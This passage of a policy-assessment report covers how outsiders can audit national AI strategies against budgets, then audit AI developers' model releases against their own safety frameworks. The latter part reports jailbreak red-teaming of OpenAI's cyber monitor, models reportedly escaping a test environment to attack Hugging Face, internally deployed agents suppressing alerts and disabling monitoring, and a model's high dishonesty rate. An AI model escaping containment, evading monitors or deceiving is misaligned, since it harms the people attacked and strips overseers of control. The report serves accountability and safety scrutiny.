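The 33 recommendations that outsiders could not verify fall under the verdict "not shown". Some of the work may be secret, particularly in national security. For example, the plan asked the White House science office to create a way for synthetic DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found no sign of one, but it notes that some biosecurity work may not be public. It would be wrong to count all 33 as failures, or to leave them out and report that the government has at least started on every remaining recommendation.

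The total of 103 also depends on how one reads the plan. An online tracker by Curl lists about 125 to 150 policy actions, depending on how one counts actions shared by several agencies. Curl used an AI model for the first round of tagging, then checked every action by hand. Counting a shared action once for each agency makes it easier to see which agencies have done nothing, but it gives more weight to actions that involve many agencies.

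Most of the gap between Britain's 76 per cent and the United States' 7 per cent probably comes from the different standards used. The British government judged whether it had met its own commitments, which were often modest, whereas the Wilson Center compared public evidence with the full text of each recommendation. Both countries did best on tasks that a department could complete by issuing a document. The Wilson Center proposes that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations, and that next year's review check for trained workers, operating sites and signed export deals.

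### Testing a duty to disclose

A duty to publish something is easier to test than a promise to improve computing or skills, because anyone can look for the publication. But the number of publications means little without knowing how many there should be. That total is missing for Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records explaining the algorithmic tools they use, so the number of published records can't show how fully they comply.

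There were seven published records in March 2024, and the total has since reached 125. Ministers gave the number as "over 70" in July 2025 and "over 36" that November. Both statements can be true, but the later one was probably based on an old count. An assessor should count the records directly and note the date.

The growth to 125 records shows that departments are publishing more, but not that most of them comply. In a written answer of February 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), minister Ian Murray said that no single mandated reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in operation across government. Without that count, nobody can work out from central records how many tools are in scope. The 125 records would mean 83 per cent compliance if there were 150 such tools, but 12.5 per cent if there were 1,000.

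Murray also explained that the standard is mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies that provide public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. This list does not include local councils. The government reports that 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities use Minute, an AI note-taker, but that use alone does not require a record. An assessor has to rule out such cases before calling a missing record a breach.

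The duty is government policy, not law, and the government enforces it through spending controls. Before a team receives money for a tool in scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This gives departments a strong reason to promise a record but a weaker one to publish it, because they can receive the money before they publish. The controls may also miss tools that need no new budget request, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to software a department already uses.

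Outsiders can still estimate compliance by building a separate list of tools, for example from contracts, ministers' speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. They check that each tool is in scope and in use, and then look for its record. If *n* tools are on the separate list and *m* of them have records, the estimated compliance rate is *m*/*n*. With *R* published records in total, the estimated number of tools in scope is

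*N* = *R* × *n* / *m*.

Suppose a researcher finds 40 such tools and 20 have records. The compliance rate would be about 50 per cent, and 125 records would imply about 250 tools in scope. These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that tools on the separate list are as likely to have records as any others. This is doubtful because departments are probably more likely to publish records for tools they also like to talk about. If so, the true compliance rate would be lower than 50 per cent and the number of tools higher than 250. Records for tools that departments no longer use would also have to be subtracted from the 125.

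The spending controls should be a better source. Each approval for a tool in scope should come with a commitment to publish a record, so the government could list each commitment beside the date of the matching record. The list would miss tools that never went through the controls, but it would show which teams had spending approved and did not publish.

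## Following a national strategy through its budget

People outside government usually learn what a ministry has spent on AI only when the ministry publishes the figure. Auditors from a supreme audit institution can go into the ministry, compare an announced sum with the contracts and payments behind it, question the officials who managed the money, and return a few years later to check whether the ministry took their advice. The French and Israeli auditors have both done this for their countries' AI strategies.

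### How the French auditors worked

On 21 February 2025 the Cour des comptes told the administrations concerned that it was opening an inquiry into France's AI strategy. From March to May its staff examined documents and made on-site checks at about twenty bodies, and interviewed about fifty people at length. The audited bodies replied in writing to the provisional findings, and the court held hearings in September. One of its chambers agreed the report's text that month, a senior committee approved it in October, and the court published it in November.

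At the French audit court, at least three magistrates must consider every report, and one of them checks the quality of the work. The court must show a draft to those it audits, a step that is optional for researchers who score AI companies. It must take the replies into account before any finding becomes final, and it prints the responses of ministers and other responsible people in an annex.

Access matters most where the published totals are unreliable. The government announced varying totals for the strategy's first phase (2018 to 2022), but the officials in charge never kept a complete record of what the state programmed, committed and spent, and they had great difficulty reconstructing one for the auditors. The government also advertised private contributions, but the auditors could not establish a reliable figure for them.

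The reconstructed figures still show roughly where the money went. An execution rate is the money spent or contractually committed, divided by the money approved or announced. The table gives these rates for the first phase, calculated from amounts in millions of euros that the Cour des comptes calls approximate.

| Component | Programmed | Committed | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 | 132% |
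| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | 89% |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | 132% |
| Business | 390 | 114 | 29% |
| Higher education (except doctorates) | 128 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 | 83% |

Total spending was modestly below budget, but the strategy was carried out unevenly. The state exceeded its research budget by a third, used less than a third of its business budget and spent nothing on the planned degree courses. If overspending on one component did not offset underspending on another, the overall rate would be 71 per cent.

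The auditors also checked whether the government had followed their earlier advice. In 2023 they made seven recommendations about the research part of the strategy. Two years later they judged that the government had carried out four fully and two partly. It had not acted on the seventh, which was to work out how many teachers and researchers with AI training the country would need and to plan for them.

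### What the 35 per cent measures

The government announced the second phase in November 2021 with a budget of €2.1 billion, of which the state would provide €1.5 billion. It later programmed €1.055 billion of state money for 2023–2025, 30 per cent less than the state share it had announced (the Cour des comptes rounds this to a third). By 30 June 2025 it had committed itself to paying €830 million and had paid €289 million.

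The 35 per cent consumption rate in the auditors' summary is payments divided by commitments, according to the detailed chapter. Because the summary gives the rate straight after the figure of €1.1 billion, a reader would naturally think the state had used 35 per cent of that sum. Rates measured against the budget or the original announcement are quite different.

| | Share of €830m committed | Share of €1,055m programmed | Share of €1,500m announced |
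|---|---|---|---|
| Committed (€830m) | – | 79% | 55% |
| Paid (€289m) | 35% | 27% | 19% |

The announced €1.5 billion is the fair denominator for judging whether the promise to the public was kept. The programmed €1,055 million is better for judging how well officials ran the programme they eventually got. Dividing payments by the full €2.1 billion would be a mistake, because that total includes money from other funders and the payments do not.

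A programme can also have paid out little of its committed money without being behind schedule. The largest programme, AI Clusters, supports nine university centres. By the end of June 2025, the state had committed all of the programme's €360 million and paid €61 million, or 17 per cent. The state made the first commitments in November 2024, for five-year grants, so equal monthly instalments would have come to about 13 per cent by that date.

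The delay came in the three years between the announcement and the first commitment. The Cour des comptes blames complicated decision-making and a habit of waiting until annual events, such as the VivaTech trade fair, to confirm decisions politically. Any investment above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months. The auditors accept that part of the delay came from sending projects back for improvement, which may have been worthwhile.

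A single large purchase, paid for quickly, can hide slow spending in the rest of a programme. By mid-2025 the French state had paid 46 per cent of the money committed to generative AI and computing. Nearly four-fifths of those payments were for an extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer, which was almost fully paid for. The state had paid 15 per cent of the money committed to everything else.

### What the French money bought

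The auditors credit the strategy with successes, especially in research. The nine clusters attracted more private co-funding than the government had required, and a separate research programme recruited 150 doctoral students. The extension of Jean Zay more than tripled its computing power, although researchers soon requested over five times the available capacity.

They also praise the government's response to ChatGPT. At the start of 2023 France had one company working on generative models, and within months it had about ten. The national AI coordinator had met many of the founders before they set up their companies or decided to build them in France. It is hard to say how much of the growth this caused. French AI start-ups of all kinds raised nearly €2 billion in 2024, about seven times what the state had paid out under the whole second phase by June 2025.

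The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, but the government gave only 1 per cent of the budget to helping ordinary businesses adopt it. The money went to a single scheme, IA Booster, which offers advice to small and medium-sized firms. About 700 firms started its paid assessment of their data and possible uses of AI, and about 120 of those that finished went on to plan a project. A further stage, in which advisers would have helped firms try out the chosen tool, never began because it had no funding.

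IA Booster had used €7.5 million of its €10 million, or 75 per cent, a better execution rate than that of the strategy as a whole. However, this was 30 per cent of the €25 million the government had originally planned. Officials defended the cut by arguing that investing in promising AI start-ups would do more to spread the technology. The national coordinator's office also considers the scheme's results mixed, because individual advice can't reach enough firms.

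Other areas got even less. The strategy provided no money after 2023 for using AI in public administration, and neither phase prioritized adapting schools, universities and adult training to AI. The strategy grew out of a 2018 report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, and the auditors found that about a third of the report's recommendations had still largely not been carried out in 2025.

An assessor who looked only at the strategy's budget would miss the AI that civil servants use on their own initiative. Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026), reporting for three government inspectorates, estimate that up to 40 per cent of public employees may be using AI this way, outside any rules.

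The government announced another €655 million in June 2026. The following month Antoine Valentin, an opposition deputy, submitted a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, asking for a goal-by-goal account of the first two phases. He singled out the goal that France should capture 10 to 15 per cent of the world market for embedded AI (AI built into devices such as cars) by 2025. That target can be checked, but none of the four indicators the government chose for the strategy in 2024 measures that market share.

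Valentin also says the Cour des comptes found that nobody steered the strategy for eight months, until a new coordinator arrived in March 2026. The auditors can't have found this, because they published their report in November 2025. The vacancy may well have been real, but the claim needs another source.

A 2026 report by the French Sénat puts the cost of the strategy at €2.4 billion, which equals the €1.3 billion committed in the first phase plus the €1.1 billion programmed in the second. If the senators added those two figures, their total mixes committed and programmed money, and it includes hundreds of millions of euros that the state had not paid by mid-2025.

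### Israel's first phase

Israel's auditors could follow a single budget from approval to deadline. In August 2021 the government approved the first phase of a national AI programme, to run until the end of 2023. *Government Resolution No. 212* set the programme's budget at about 550 million new shekels (NIS) and required the finance ministry to provide an "authorization to commit", permission to sign contracts up to a limit. The money went through the Telem Forum, a voluntary group of public bodies that share the cost of large research projects.

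The State Comptroller of Israel examined the programme between June 2023 and March 2024 and published the results in November 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence – National Preparedness*. The audit covered the innovation, defence and finance ministries, the National Security Council, the Innovation Authority and the committee that funds universities. The table shows its findings in millions of shekels. The fourth row is the total minus the three components the audit reports.

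| Component | Approved | Realised by end of 2023 | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 77% |
| Human capital | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Everything else | 38 | 18 | 47% |
| Total | 550 | 220 | 40% |

Computing made up almost half of the budget, so it accounts for most of the shortfall. The execution rate for the rest of the programme was 68 per cent. The defence ministry's research directorate had agreed with its partners to set up infrastructure for training large models, but the auditors found that it had missed the deadline.

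The State Comptroller uses "realised" for signed agreements, and notes that agreements worth tens of millions of shekels were still unfulfilled. The largest one identified is a NIS 37 million contract with an international company for a Hebrew and Arabic language model. The research directorate signed it on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase, and expected the first model by mid-2025.

Without that contract, the execution rate for language processing is

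(138 − 37) / 180 = 101 / 180 = 56 per cent,

down from 77 per cent, and the rate for the whole programme falls from 40 to 33 per cent. (The auditors describe the contract as about a quarter of the money allocated to language processing. It is about a fifth of the money allocated and about a quarter of the money realised.)

Both versions are defensible. The resolution authorised commitments, so a contract signed on the last day uses that authority. But the signature did not benefit a citizen who wanted to write to a ministry in Arabic and get an answer from a language model. An assessor should give both rates and the date of the contract, since the deadline may have partly prompted a signature on the last day.

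The human capital figures also don't show some of the work left undone. The partners had set aside about NIS 24 million to recruit university staff and NIS 20 million for research grants, but the universities committee had carried out neither by the end of the phase. These sums can't both be part of the NIS 62 million for human capital, because that would leave only NIS 18 million for everything else, and the auditors count NIS 34 million as realised. The grants may have come from another part of the budget.

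A third rate in the audit is much lower, at about 5 per cent (the rounded sums give 4.4 per cent). The State Comptroller calculates it by comparing the money realised in the first phase with the roughly NIS 5 billion cost of a programme that an expert committee led by Orna Berry recommended in December 2020. This rate measures ambition, because the government never adopted the committee's full plan. Most of the gap arose because the government approved only about a tenth of the NIS 5 billion for the first phase, and the rest because it did not use all the money it had approved.

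By the experts' numbers, the share of a recommendation that was carried out also depends on the unit of measurement. The universities committee awarded about 50 scholarships, or 5 per cent of the 1,000 that Berry's committee had recommended. Measured by annual spending, the share was 10 per cent.

The State Comptroller attributes much of the failure to a lack of leadership. No body had overall responsibility for the programme, and the Telem Forum had no budgetary authority over its members. The innovation ministry wrote a broader national programme in 2022 but stopped pursuing it after a change of government. The war that broke out in October 2023 probably disrupted the last three months of the phase, but by then the programme had been running for more than two years.

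The second phase also started late. The government approved NIS 500 million in February 2023 for 2023 to 2026, but the members of the Telem Forum didn't sign their agreement until September 2024, and it covered 2024 to 2027. The auditors cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of the money would be used in 2023 and 2024, the first half of the original period.

The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced that agreement as the launch of a second phase with NIS 500 million. The government had approved the money 19 months earlier, and the first of the programme's four years had already passed. Someone who started with the announcement would therefore have wrongly recorded new money and a programme beginning on time.

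### Israel since the audit

According to The Jerusalem Post, in September 2025 the government adopted the recommendations of another committee, led by Jacob Nagel, and ordered the creation of a national AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. The decision responds to the State Comptroller's main complaint, that nobody was in charge. Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* gives the directorate's budget as NIS 120 million for 2025–2026 and reports that the government would approve a multi-year plan within 120 days, or by about January 2026.

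The government missed that deadline by about five months. It approved a preliminary work plan in May 2026 (JNS, *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*) and a national plan in June (JNS, *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse*). The June plan includes a target of 100,000 processing units for research, industry and national security (The Pioneer, *Israel approves National AI Plan to boost technological self-reliance and innovation*).

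The funding is less clear than the target. Nagel had envisaged NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* compares the directorate's own plan with that figure. According to another article in The Jerusalem Post, the directorate's guaranteed income was to be only NIS 13 million a year from 2027, for salaries and running costs. Computing had the lowest execution rate in the first phase, so an assessor should look for signed contracts before crediting the government with the 100,000 units.

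The State Comptroller returned to the subject in 2026 with a survey of 70 public bodies, including most ministries and several hospitals and large cities. The Jerusalem Post reports that 58 per cent had received no dedicated budget for AI projects in the years examined. The bodies listed 144 projects, of which 68 per cent were still in development or being piloted. About 80 per cent of the bodies named dedicated funding as the support they most needed. That answer deserves some scepticism, because most public bodies would tell an auditor that they need more money.

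### Twelve countries and a few answers

EUROSAI's parallel audit extends this kind of work to 12 countries. Israel's auditors coordinated it from May 2024 to December 2025. The participating institutions chose nine subjects by vote and turned them into more than 92 questions, some open and some with yes-or-no or numerical answers. The coordinators then sorted the open answers under common headings to compare them.

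EUROSAI reports that 45 per cent of countries have a clearly defined AI budget. In the others, AI spending is part of larger budgets for digital services, innovation or particular ministries, so it is hard to tell how much the state spends on AI or to calculate an execution rate. Most of these countries therefore could not produce even the imperfect tables that exist for France and Israel.

The 45 per cent is five of the 11 countries that answered. The share across all 12 is 42 per cent if the twelfth has no defined budget and 50 per cent if it has one, so the finding that no more than half of the countries have a defined budget holds either way.

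The findings on how countries divide their AI money are weaker, because they come from only five responses and each country used its own categories. Countries that track their AI spending were probably more likely to answer, so the five may not be typical. EUROSAI cites an unnamed country that directs 49 per cent of its AI budget to high-performance computing. Israel's first phase gave computing NIS 270 million out of 550 million, which is also 49 per cent. If Israel is that country, the figure suggests heavy investment in computing but comes from a budget of which 11 per cent was realised.

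At least one response count also seems wrong. EUROSAI reports that 67 per cent of countries use European or other international funds for AI, 56 per cent use partnerships with private companies and 22 per cent use competitions or similar methods. It says these figures are based on ten responses, but ten responses can only produce multiples of 10 per cent. The figures match six, five and two countries out of nine, rounded to the nearest per cent.

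Readers can check some of the answers against national audit reports, but by March 2026 only six of the 12 institutions had published one.

### What a budget cannot show

A government can spend money as it promised and still achieve little, so even a perfect execution rate does not show that a programme worked. In the first phase of its strategy, France paid for about a dozen "AI Challenges", in which developers worked on problems set by companies and public bodies. An evaluation by the economy ministry's enterprise directorate found that these organisations adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten. In Israel, the bodies that awarded the AI scholarships had no information on whether the scholarships had increased the country's supply of researchers.

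Audits also arrive late. The State Comptroller published the findings on Israel's first phase almost 11 months after that phase ended, by which time the partners had signed their agreement for the second. France launched its third phase in February 2025, two weeks before the Cour des comptes announced its inquiry. The Cour criticises the government for starting the second and third phases without a full evaluation of what came before. Its first recommendation was a stronger central office for AI policy by the end of 2025, which left the government a few weeks at most to act.

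Some of this delay is unavoidable because thorough checking takes time. The auditors could reduce it by publishing the basic table of approved, committed and paid sums every year and saving their interpretation for the full audit. France's investment secretariat already sends Parliament quarterly financial reports on the wider programme that funds the AI strategy, although the auditors found that the bodies involved still had trouble reconciling their figures.

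Spending less than planned can also be the right decision. France drew up its second phase in 2021, when even the scientists it consulted for the main research programme did not regard generative AI as a priority. After ChatGPT appeared, the government stopped some schemes that seemed unconvincing, cut back others and budgeted €136 million for generative AI and computing. Following the 2021 plan exactly would have raised the execution rate but probably made the strategy worse.

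The new priority explains why France moved money within the €1,055 million, but not why the total was €445 million lower than announced. The auditors attributed that shortfall largely to pressure on public finances. The AI Clusters lost a fifth of their planned €450 million and two of their seven years while the selection was under way, and the auditors found that this made the projects less ambitious.

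To tell a change of plan from a failure, an assessor can check whether the government decided on the change before the money went unspent, and what it used the money for instead. France's generative AI programmes, launched from June 2023, are evidence of a new use, although the government never clearly formalised the strategy's new direction. Israel's State Comptroller describes no decision to give up the computing infrastructure that the partners had agreed to build. When the phase ended, they had used NIS 30 million of the 270 million.

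## Checking a model release against the developer's own framework

An outsider can check a model release against the developer's safety framework using two public documents. The framework sets out what the developer must do before release, and the model's system card contains the developer's own report of its tests and safeguards. Release dates are also known, but AI companies don't publish budgets for keeping their safety promises.

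### From framework to system card

The assessor first has to find the version of the framework in force on the day of release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose system card appeared on 5 February 2026, that was version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* links the model's risk rating to that version, so there is little doubt that it applied.

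The next step is to find the risk level the developer declared and list the duties it triggers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the model the company's first High rating for cybersecurity. High means a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out, because the model passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

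Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious and wrote on X that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The list of duties is the same either way, because OpenAI wrote in the card that it was activating the safeguards that go with the rating.

The assessor then looks for evidence on each duty. The table does this for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Duty for a model rated High in cybersecurity | Evidence in the system card | Verdict |
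|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | A general description of access controls, monitoring and security teams | Not shown |
| Safeguards against misuse before external release | Refusal training, automated monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks | Met, if OpenAI's judgement that they suffice is accepted |
| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI itself considers inadequate for this purpose | Disputed |
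| Contributions to better cyber defence | A free security tool for selected open-source projects | Met |
| Publication of test results, safeguards and reasons for release | The card itself | Met |

The second row shows how much a framework can leave to the company. In two campaigns lasting 3,526 hours, testers attacked the automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat a safeguard across many requests, and 132 cases in which the monitor missed something it should have blocked. The UK's AI Security Institute built another universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 attempts per request, this jailbreak succeeded on about 78 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

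OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find and its monitoring to catch people who used them. The framework lets OpenAI's leaders make this judgement, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, so a reader who thinks a jailbreak that takes experts ten hours is not very hard to find has not established a breach. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands and which it only allows or encourages, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

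After reading the card, the assessor should ask the developer about any gaps, and keep asking if the answer is incomplete. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives an example from Google. The essay presents the work of the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that accuses several companies of breaking their promises, so it is a critic's account. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google promises in its framework to carry out new evaluations after a material increase in performance.

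A Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run additional safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had been using 3.1 Pro all along. The first answer alone would have supported a verdict of "met", but the later events make "not shown" more accurate for that week.

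Every finding also needs a date, because companies edit system cards after release. OpenAI published the card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 and changed it on 9 September. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Someone who saved only the later version might wrongly believe that the warning was there at launch.

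### One disputed clause

The third row of the table led to a public dispute. The Preparedness Framework's list of safeguards for a High cyber rating includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model from, for example, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. The list sets no other condition for requiring them.

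The neighbouring column, which describes the risks, does contain one. There, OpenAI warns that models able to bypass its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack.

Within a week of the release, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore violated SB 53, California's AI safety law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber rating coincides with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI had given the same explanation in the system card,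 so it clarified the rule on the day it released the model, not before.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, the verdict is almost certainly "not met". On that reading, OpenAI needed adequate safeguards against misalignment for its employees' use of the model. But the company wrote in the card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the framework requires OpenAI to justify its safeguards. The framework also lets OpenAI argue that a model is safe because it lacks autonomous capability, but OpenAI would have had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, with evidence.

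If OpenAI's reading is right, the question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations, which supports OpenAI. But a US government testing centre observed the model making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The verdict on this reading is "not shown".

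OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it could not rule out that the rating was warranted, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy without a reliable way to rule that ability out. The two abilities also overlap. A model that can automate an entire cyberattack nearly meets OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had written that it could not rule out such automation.

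The wording favours the Midas Project. Another table in the framework already indicates that a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category may need a report on misalignment safeguards. The cyber clause would add very little if it applied only to autonomous models. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous.

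However, the ambiguity predates February 2026. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a blog post published on the day version 2 came out, says in a footnote that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety in the same post, so he had no wish to help the company. But OpenAI wrote the clause and had almost ten months to clarify it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, though it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way.

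On either reading, OpenAI did not show that it had kept the promise. The ambiguity matters more in deciding whether the company should pay a fine.

Later events make the risk that the clause addressed look more serious, but they don't settle what OpenAI had promised in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and experts again questioned whether the same safeguards were in place, according to Fortune (2026). But the clause covers large-scale internal deployment, and these models were in testing, so it may not have applied. In October, OpenAI reported discovering that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which is closer to what the clause was meant to prevent.

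A numerical limit can make such disputes much shorter. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the company from deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 per cent on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. An assessor need only check whether the framework contains such an exception and, if it does not, record "not met".

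### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as the framework required by California law. The document covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes risk tiers from 1 to 3.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by failing to publish risk assessments that its new framework called for (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards for GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not assign any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new framework as an explanation of how its practices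 align with particular regulations.

OpenAI promises less in its new framework than this complaint implies. It writes that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". It does not promise to publish a tier for every model, and it does not define the tiers for harmful manipulation.

The missing cyber tier hardly matters in practice. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. The definition of Critical is almost identical to that of Tier 3, so readers can infer the tier.

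Loss of control is the more serious gap, because the Preparedness Framework has no category of that name. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates how severe and probable this risk is. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists many relevant tests, including whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitors. But Forlini found no section that corresponds to the loss-of-control category, so readers can see much of the evidence but not OpenAI's overall estimate.

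The wording of OpenAI's framework gives the company a good defence against the narrow claim that it had to publish tiers. OpenAI made a broader promise to publish details of its loss-of-control assessment, and the safer verdict on that promise is "not shown" until someone has also checked the "other reporting". The obvious place to look would be the separate model report that the framework mentions for each model.

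### What California enforces

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties that depend on the severity of each violation.

Developers still decide almost everything else, including which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards to apply. They can also change the rules. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than that companies adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. Gallagher objects that the law sets weak minimum standards, requires no independent check that a company followed its framework, and does not stop a company from weakening a promise that becomes inconvenient. The essay also cites the policy writer Dean Ball,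 who sees the law's lack of detail as a possible strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

Companies can limit their legal exposure by putting their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Gallagher, the legal document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI did something similar in May. Its legal framework covers disasters starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas its voluntary Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the Preparedness Framework is much more specific about what OpenAI will do when a model becomes dangerous.

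This division affects how assessors should describe a breach. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. Since May, OpenAI has been able to argue that breaking a rule found only in that document does not violate SB 53. A critic could reply that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices. An assessor should therefore record separately whether the company broke its promise and whether it broke the law.

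Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but those that do accept more detailed duties. The code specifies four risks that signatories must assess, including harmful manipulation. That probably explains why OpenAI's newer framework covers harmful manipulation, although the company had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

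OpenAI also makes some promises only for Europe. If it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident, it will reassess those risks and update its report on the model as appropriate. It will decide every six months whether its most capable models need a new report, and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the code. These promises make it possible to test what a company does long after release, but outsiders cannot check everything because the public framework only summarizes the one OpenAI keeps for EU purposes.

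### What officials have done

In February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta announced a formal inquiry into OpenAI in September, but the inquiry concerned the July Hugging Face attack. He followed it with a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

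Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's general unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Neither is under SB 53. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, and that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations.

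The unfair competition claim offers another way to enforce a published promise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's statements about safety deceived the public (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A company could lose such a case even if its framework were too vague for anyone to prove a breach. The state seeks penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but it also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, which could cost far more.

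OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety.

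Assessors also need to check official statements against the framework's categories. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI "released". Other accounts describe models that escaped from an internal test. The Preparedness Framework sets different duties for external release and internal use, so an assessor who relied on the press release could apply the wrong rules.

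### Promises withdrawn before they fall due

Changes to a framework create a separate problem, because a company may remove a commitment without ever having broken it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a series of commitments to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. In February 2026, version 3 dropped the core commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety requirements.

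Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

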